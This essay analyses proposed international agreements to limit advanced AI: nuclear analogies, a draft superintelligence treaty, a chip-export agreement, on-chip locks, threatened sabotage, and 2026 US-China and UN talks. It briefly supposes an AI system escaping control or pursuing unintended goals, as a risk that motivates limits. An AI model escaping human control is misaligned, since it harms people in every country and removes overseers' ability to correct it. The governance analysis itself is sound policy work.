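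By 1946 every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. There is no similar consensus about the dangers of advanced AI. McNamara notes that some experts see little scientific evidence that it threatens human existence. In 2023 Robichaud compared the field to nuclear science in the 1930s, when researchers could foresee harm but nobody knew what form it would take. AI researchers at that time had not agreed on which activities were unsafe, whereas the IAEA's inspectors know which activities lead to a bomb.

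But governments all knew about Hiroshima in 1946 and still did not agree on a treaty. They also tightened the nuclear rules gradually, often after a shock such as India's test, and they might do the same for AI. This is reassuring only if they can still respond after the first serious accident.

Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would already believe in the danger, and cites a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China. The assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but the statement doesn't show whether governments will come to believe in the danger, because its signatories spoke only for themselves.

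Governments may also worry about different dangers. A government that mainly fears terrorists with AI-designed viruses has a reason to support a non-proliferation agreement, and one that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to accept a mutual limit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theory model of the AI race to include cumulative risks from misuse, spread and AI that pursues unintended goals, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

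### Whether the rivals must first be vulnerable

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, they think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and how restraint would benefit them.

The dates fit this argument, but France and China had also tested weapons between 1946 and 1968, and one case cannot show which change was necessary. The NPT also did not limit either superpower's arsenal, so it is better evidence about agreements to stop weapons from spreading than about agreements between rivals to limit their own.

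The United States and China can already destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, who modelled bargaining over treaties, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. A state could not test a disarming first strike in advance, and its opponent could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion, and z is smaller than many people fear.

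AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* suggests instead that superintelligence might neutralise nuclear forces, perhaps through cyberattacks, and that China would rationally regard an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. Fearon has the stronger technical argument, because a plan to disarm a nuclear power must work almost perfectly the first time. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken fear could still lead China to attack American data centres or seek an agreement to stop the project.

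An AI system that escaped control in either the United States or China could also harm people in the other country, whichever was ahead. This would give even the country that was ahead a reason to want limits on both sides. Nuclear weapons gave the United States the same reason only after the Soviet Union had built enough of them. But the risk of losing control of AI is still disputed, whereas the destructive power of a missile was obvious to both the American and Soviet governments.

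### What governments have said they want

American officials have defended their country's lead and resisted global control. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China, India and France supported. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

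Washington has been more willing to talk directly with Beijing. A summit in November 2023 produced an agreement on further dialogue, which McNamara calls "nebulous". A year later the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States has been inconsistent about the spread of AI. It restricts chip exports, but its July 2025 action plan encouraged open models and sales of American AI to allies. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The sanction d therefore shrinks when Washington wants the sale, much as it did when Washington wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

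China's public position conflicts with an agreement to prevent the spread of advanced AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries from doing so. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These proposals focus on access and common rules, and would not limit frontier AI.

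It is harder to tell what China would gain from a mutual limit. China would gain a great deal if its leaders fear an American superintelligence. But Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans make the breakthroughs, expecting to put them to better use. In that case, a limit would deprive China of the research it hoped to copy.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lose sales under either kind of agreement. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and Japan has restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment since 2023. Both countries have already accepted some of the cost of an anti-spread policy, though under American pressure. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need and also have factories in China to protect.

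Taiwan also presents a diplomatic problem, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object to its signing a treaty. The nuclear regime offers a way around this, since the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Middle powers have already shown how they might react to a two-class system. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced rules that would have given 18 allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Poland, an American ally placed in the capped group, objected to having a lower status than Germany, even though it had little prospect of leading in AI. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before companies had to comply.

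Some middle powers might prefer a mutual limit. McNamara suggests that the European Union could start a series of reciprocal restraints, because it gives military advantage less weight than the United States, China and Russia do, and a slower race would help it keep up. But France is promoting its own AI companies and in February 2025 announced more than €100 billion of planned investment. Russia is further behind, and President Putin has predicted that whichever power leads in AI will dominate the global order.

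States with little AI industry have mainly asked for help using the technology. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Their request resembles the one that shaped Article IV of the NPT. These states would give up little under an agreement to limit the spread of AI, so access to models and training might be enough to win their support. An accident in a leading country would harm them too, so they also have an interest in a mutual limit, though they have no power to bring one about.

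### The case against the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others cite bold plans such as the 1946 proposals to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

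This is a good reply to critics who merely list differences, since a difference can itself explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It is weaker as a defence of particular proposals. Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her review cannot show whether another comparison would have taught more. Governments once discussed international ownership of uranium mines, but that is not evidence that international ownership of chips would work.

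Horowitz and Kahn make the strongest case against using nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. If cheap, freely available AI models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the most advanced ones will not prevent the uses that matter. They also argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work, and recommend following bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

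Their argument is convincing against a regime for AI in general, but less so against limits on a few very large training runs whose results might be dangerous in new ways. Vermeer (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He finds that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering.

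The aviation model avoids the unanimity problem. The aviation organisation's council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so no single state can block one. A state that cannot meet a standard does not have to accept it, but notifies the others of the difference. Most states comply because they want their aircraft to be able to land abroad. A shared method for testing AI models could spread in the same way if buyers demanded it, but a limit on the most powerful systems could not, because a state that ignored it might gain an advantage over those that complied.

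## How proposed AI agreements deal with states that refuse

A single state that stays out might defeat a limit on the most powerful AI systems, so proposals for such limits include ways to make refusal unattractive, such as withholding chips from states that refuse, building controls into the chips, or threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

### A treaty run by two governments

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission.

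None of the draft's fifteen articles is devoted to entry into force. In practice the treaty could begin with the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The drafters think no agreement would be viable without both. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. The two governments would therefore soon need other countries to join.

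Suppose every required state has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. Two states would both agree 64 per cent of the time, and five would all agree 33 per cent. The 44 states that the test-ban treaty requires would all agree about once in 18,000 attempts. This comparison overstates the draft's advantage, because the United States and China would probably be the two hardest states to persuade.

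Other states could join, but with much less power. The council would decide by consensus and could veto decisions by the technical body that monitors compliance. It could amend the treaty on its own, and the other parties could only make recommendations. An NPT amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, whereas a state that joined this treaty would accept in advance whatever the council later agreed. The drafters compare the council to the Board of Governors in the nuclear regime, but that Board has 35 members and decides by vote.

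American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² operations, and either could refuse. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach that level in a week. So a Brazilian university could need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a modest project.

In return, members could own large numbers of AI chips and keep running existing models. They would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. The technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to non-members. Sales of chip-making machines would need the council's consensus, even when the buyer was a member, to guard against a state joining, building up an industry and then leaving. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power inside member countries, unless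 the parties banned that too.

### Who could stop a response

Under the draft, a party accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Inspecting a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft implies that findings of violation would also require consensus, in which case each could block a finding against itself.

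Article XII avoids this obstacle by letting any party with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, without the council's approval. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The council would review each action afterwards, but if it needed consensus to condemn one, the United States could block condemnation of an American strike. The snapback clause in the Iran deal also made enforcement the default, but it only restored sanctions.

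The parties would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. That promise would matter most between the United States and China, where it would also be hardest to believe. A government that had just lost a major data centre would have to accept its attacker's judgement that the evidence against it was credible and the strike was proportionate.

Non-members would not have promised anything under the treaty. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The drafters argue that the speed and scale of the threat could justify acting before an attack, but many governments reject such preventive strikes. The treaty therefore could not make a strike on a non-member lawful, though it could settle how members respond to one.

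Cheating could also be hard to prove. The drafters estimate that 100 H100 chips could reach the prohibited level in about four months, and they accept that smaller clusters may be quite difficult to find. A single training run at that level would not necessarily be dangerous, because they deliberately set the limit below the leading models of 2025. But governments would be left arguing over whether a small violation justified a large response.

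### Leaving the treaty, and ending it

The draft copies the NPT's language on withdrawal, including "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but sets stricter terms. A departing state would give twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or disable them under supervision. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

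North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The AI draft is meant to prevent a similar result, but a government determined to leave might refuse to hand anything over. The drafters recognise this and suggest stronger measures that they left out of the text. For example, the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut them down, or put important equipment in third countries that could confiscate it.

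The treaty would have no fixed term, so it would also need a way to end. Its drafters think the limits might last for decades. They suggest lifting them only after researchers have spent years solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and governments have strong controls against misuse and theft. But people could disagree about whether these conditions had been met. Either the United States or China could keep the limits in force by withholding its consent, much as one permanent member of the Security Council can stop the others from lifting sanctions.

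Consensus would make the limits hard to loosen, as the drafters want, but also hard to tighten. The limits would need regular tightening because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to the historical trend the drafters cite. The technical body's director-general could lower the limit for thirty days in an emergency, but the council would have to agree to keep it there. Partly for this reason, the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. If some of that research continued despite the ban and a state vetoed a lower limit, developers could gradually train more powerful systems within the existing one.

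The draft treaty does not need dozens of states to agree before it can begin, but it does not explain why the other members should trust two rivals to write their rules. The council can add members, which would make the treaty more legitimate but also give more governments a veto.

### Chips for states that accept inspection

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that could start without China. It needs the active participation of only a small group of suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would sell the best AI chips in large quantities only to countries that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. An International AI Agency would set that standard and check compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share in the technology's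 benefits.

A state that refused would keep its ordinary computers, because the penalty would cover only the best AI chips, which Belfield and his co-authors estimated at less than one in 400,000 of all chips. It could also change its mind later, pass inspection and start buying the AI chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not protect a state, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Suppliers could therefore renew the penalty by withholding each new generation.

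Belfield notes that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A state that wants to make the most advanced chips needs cooperation at every step, so a company with a monopoly on any one step can stop it.

Finished chips are much harder to control, because a smuggler needs only one dishonest reseller. The draft superintelligence treaty estimates that smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Belfield proposes a register that gives each chip a unique identity and records every transfer. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it.

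The suppliers' power would weaken as other countries learned to make good chips. In the ten-state example with a civilian value of 2, if home-made chips reduce the sanction on outsiders from 2 to 1, the payments needed to keep the same eight members rise from 15 to 21. If the chips also reduce the cost of building frontier AI from 3 to 2, the payments rise to 28. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought that other countries were years, if not decades, from making these chips on their own. A year later, the superintelligence treaty proposal described China's domestic supply chain as emerging, with some notable AI chips already in production.

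Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because China objects to the export controls that the agreement would rely on. This membership would make the agreement easier to start but leave out the second-largest AI power. Belfield replies that existing controls already deny China the best chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. His reply holds only if Chinese leaders believe that an agency run by American allies would ever certify China.

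Belfield acknowledges that critics might call the agreement an unfair division of the world, and that other buyers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could object to losing access. The United States has already moved towards restricting access to chips, without an inspectorate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, from 19 November 2026, exporters need American licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Under Belfield's proposal, the five countries could earn access by passing an inspection.

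### Locks inside the chips

Both proposals would be easier to enforce if some of the rules were built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a June 2025 paper that draws on nuclear and chemical-weapons controls, proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. It would combine on-chip limits with licences, chip tracking and caps on production.

Belfield describes one such lock, in which a small processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The time a chip took to answer a coded signal could also show roughly where it was. A chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer to reply, and the delay would be harder to fake than a reported GPS position.

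With locks like these, a state could not benefit from what it had bought after breaking its promises. An AI agreement could then be enforced in a way the NPT cannot, since a supplier cannot switch off enriched uranium. The locks would also provide the remote control that Finke considered necessary for great powers to have more than their reputations at stake.

But somebody has to hold the keys that renew the certificates. If the United States alone held them, every other country would depend on its goodwill. If renewal required both the United States and China, either could shut down everyone's data centres by refusing, whereas if a shutdown required both to agree, either could protect a cheat. A vote among several key-holders would avoid these extremes, but governments would have to accept that a majority could switch off computers on which their hospitals and armies might rely.

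Governments would also need better technology. The paper proposing the superintelligence treaty cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip locks secure enough to use against a capable state that feared being caught. Chips already in use would need new equipment, and a state with its own chip factories could make chips without the locks.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

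Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. In their view, fear of this response should deter states from trying.

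They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already exists to some degree. To make it more stable, they recommended that governments agree on the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and models from terrorists and rogue states.

Sabotage needs nobody's consent, so no state can block it by staying out of an agreement. This also makes it dangerous, because each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, and the rival would then decide how to retaliate.

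Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. In a 2025 reply, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work and warned that it could cause escalation. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack, and such an attack is easy to detect, but a saboteur would have to judge how close a secret project was to success. If the most important step was a better algorithm, satellite pictures of a data centre would not reveal it. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since its owner could have copies of the model elsewhere.

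Whether a government would benefit from attacking a rival's superintelligence project depends heavily on how likely it thinks the project is to succeed. Suppose the rival's success would do the government 100 units of harm, an attack would halve the chance of that success, and retaliation would do 15 units of harm. If the government thinks the rival has a 20 per cent chance of success, an attack prevents 10 units of harm on average, which is less than retaliation would cause. At 40 per cent, an attack prevents 20 units and becomes worthwhile. The rival can avoid an attack by abandoning the project, but it can also hide its progress, which makes mistakes more likely.

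The draft treaty's Protective Actions rely on much the same threat. The treaty adds a published limit, inspections and a requirement to explain each attack and state when it will end. These would reduce the danger of misjudgement if the parties kept to them. Without the treaty, governments could still make the threat, but they would have no agreed limit for judging a rival's conduct.

| | Superintelligence treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Locked chips | Threatened sabotage |
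|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to start? | In practice, the United States and China | A few chip-supplying governments | The chip-makers' governments, and any state that installs the chips | Nobody's |
| What do joiners receive? | Chips for permitted uses | The best chips, in quantity | Chips that keep working | There is nothing to join |
| What happens to non-members? | They lose chip supplies and may face attack | They cannot buy the best chips in quantity | They get no licences, but can use unlocked chips | Any state may become a target |
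| Who judges a violation? | The Executive Council, or a state acting alone | The inspection agency | Whoever controls the licences | Each rival |
| Who can block a response? | Either council member can block a joint one; nobody can block a state acting alone | A supplier can undermine it by continuing to sell | Any key-holder, if all must agree to a shutdown | Nobody |
| How does a party leave? | With 12 months' notice, giving up or disabling its large clusters | By ceasing to comply, which ends its access to new chips | By replacing the chips | It cannot |
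| Which consent problem does it solve? | Waiting for dozens of states | Waiting for China | Members that take the benefits and then break the rules | Every hold-out |
| Which one does it leave? | Two states rule the others | China stays outside, and supply denial weakens | Who holds the keys | No agreed limit on force |

### What Trump and Xi agreed

No government has adopted any of these plans. The United States and China have come closest to starting talks on limits, through three meetings between President Trump and President Xi in 2026. At the second, in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The fact sheet uses "super intelligence",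 Trump's preferred term, to mean AI, so the dialogue's title does not limit it to systems far beyond human ability.

These steps resemble the early stages of the path suggested alongside the draft treaty, which starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Later, the two governments would tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Trump showed little interest in going that far. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes".

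The leaders also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that, at the UN General Assembly that week, Trump said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should work together to prevent its misuse.

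Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

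China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. CNA noted that the White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting, so the more specific promise rests on Bessent's interview.

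Even in Bessent's version, the promise is vague. An officer who took a few seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI would be "involved", and the two governments have not said which military actions are major. Neither has offered the other a way to verify compliance. Such a promise is easy to make if both armed forces already intend to keep people in charge of large operations. It could still help in a crisis by giving each side a reason to ask whether a person had ordered an attack.

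Bessent kept the promise separate from the race to develop AI, saying in the same interview, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" that day, but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, although he had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The last two remarks are compatible if he would accept a bargain with China but not a worldwide body. His remarks would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that slowed American development.

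Disputes over chips could disrupt the talks. China has threatened countermeasures against the new American licensing rule, and a bill in Congress would restrict sales of chip-making machines to China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the prospects for AI safety talks had probably narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see a fight within the American government and did not know whom to talk to. Belfield's proposed agreement would offer access to chips as a reward for accepting safety rules, but the United States is also restricting chips to stay ahead of China, whose cooperation it needs for those rules.

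### The UN's two AI bodies

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and assess published research. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is a forum for governments and other groups, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI.

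In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. The United States could not block the appointments, but the panel has no power over American companies or the American government. The panel may still help narrow the disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is, which affects what governments are willing to sign.

Neither UN body can bind a state. The US-China dialogue and incident channel are political commitments to talk, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, is a political promise about military decisions. None of them limits the training of AI systems. The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons commits governments only to two more years of work.

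The UN Security Council could impose binding rules even on states that had refused to sign a treaty, as it did on nuclear terrorism in Resolution 1540. A similar resolution could require all states to track AI chips or prevent prohibited training runs. This would make a bargain between the United States and China legally binding worldwide without a new treaty. But Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution, and either the United States or China could later veto any penalty for breaking it.
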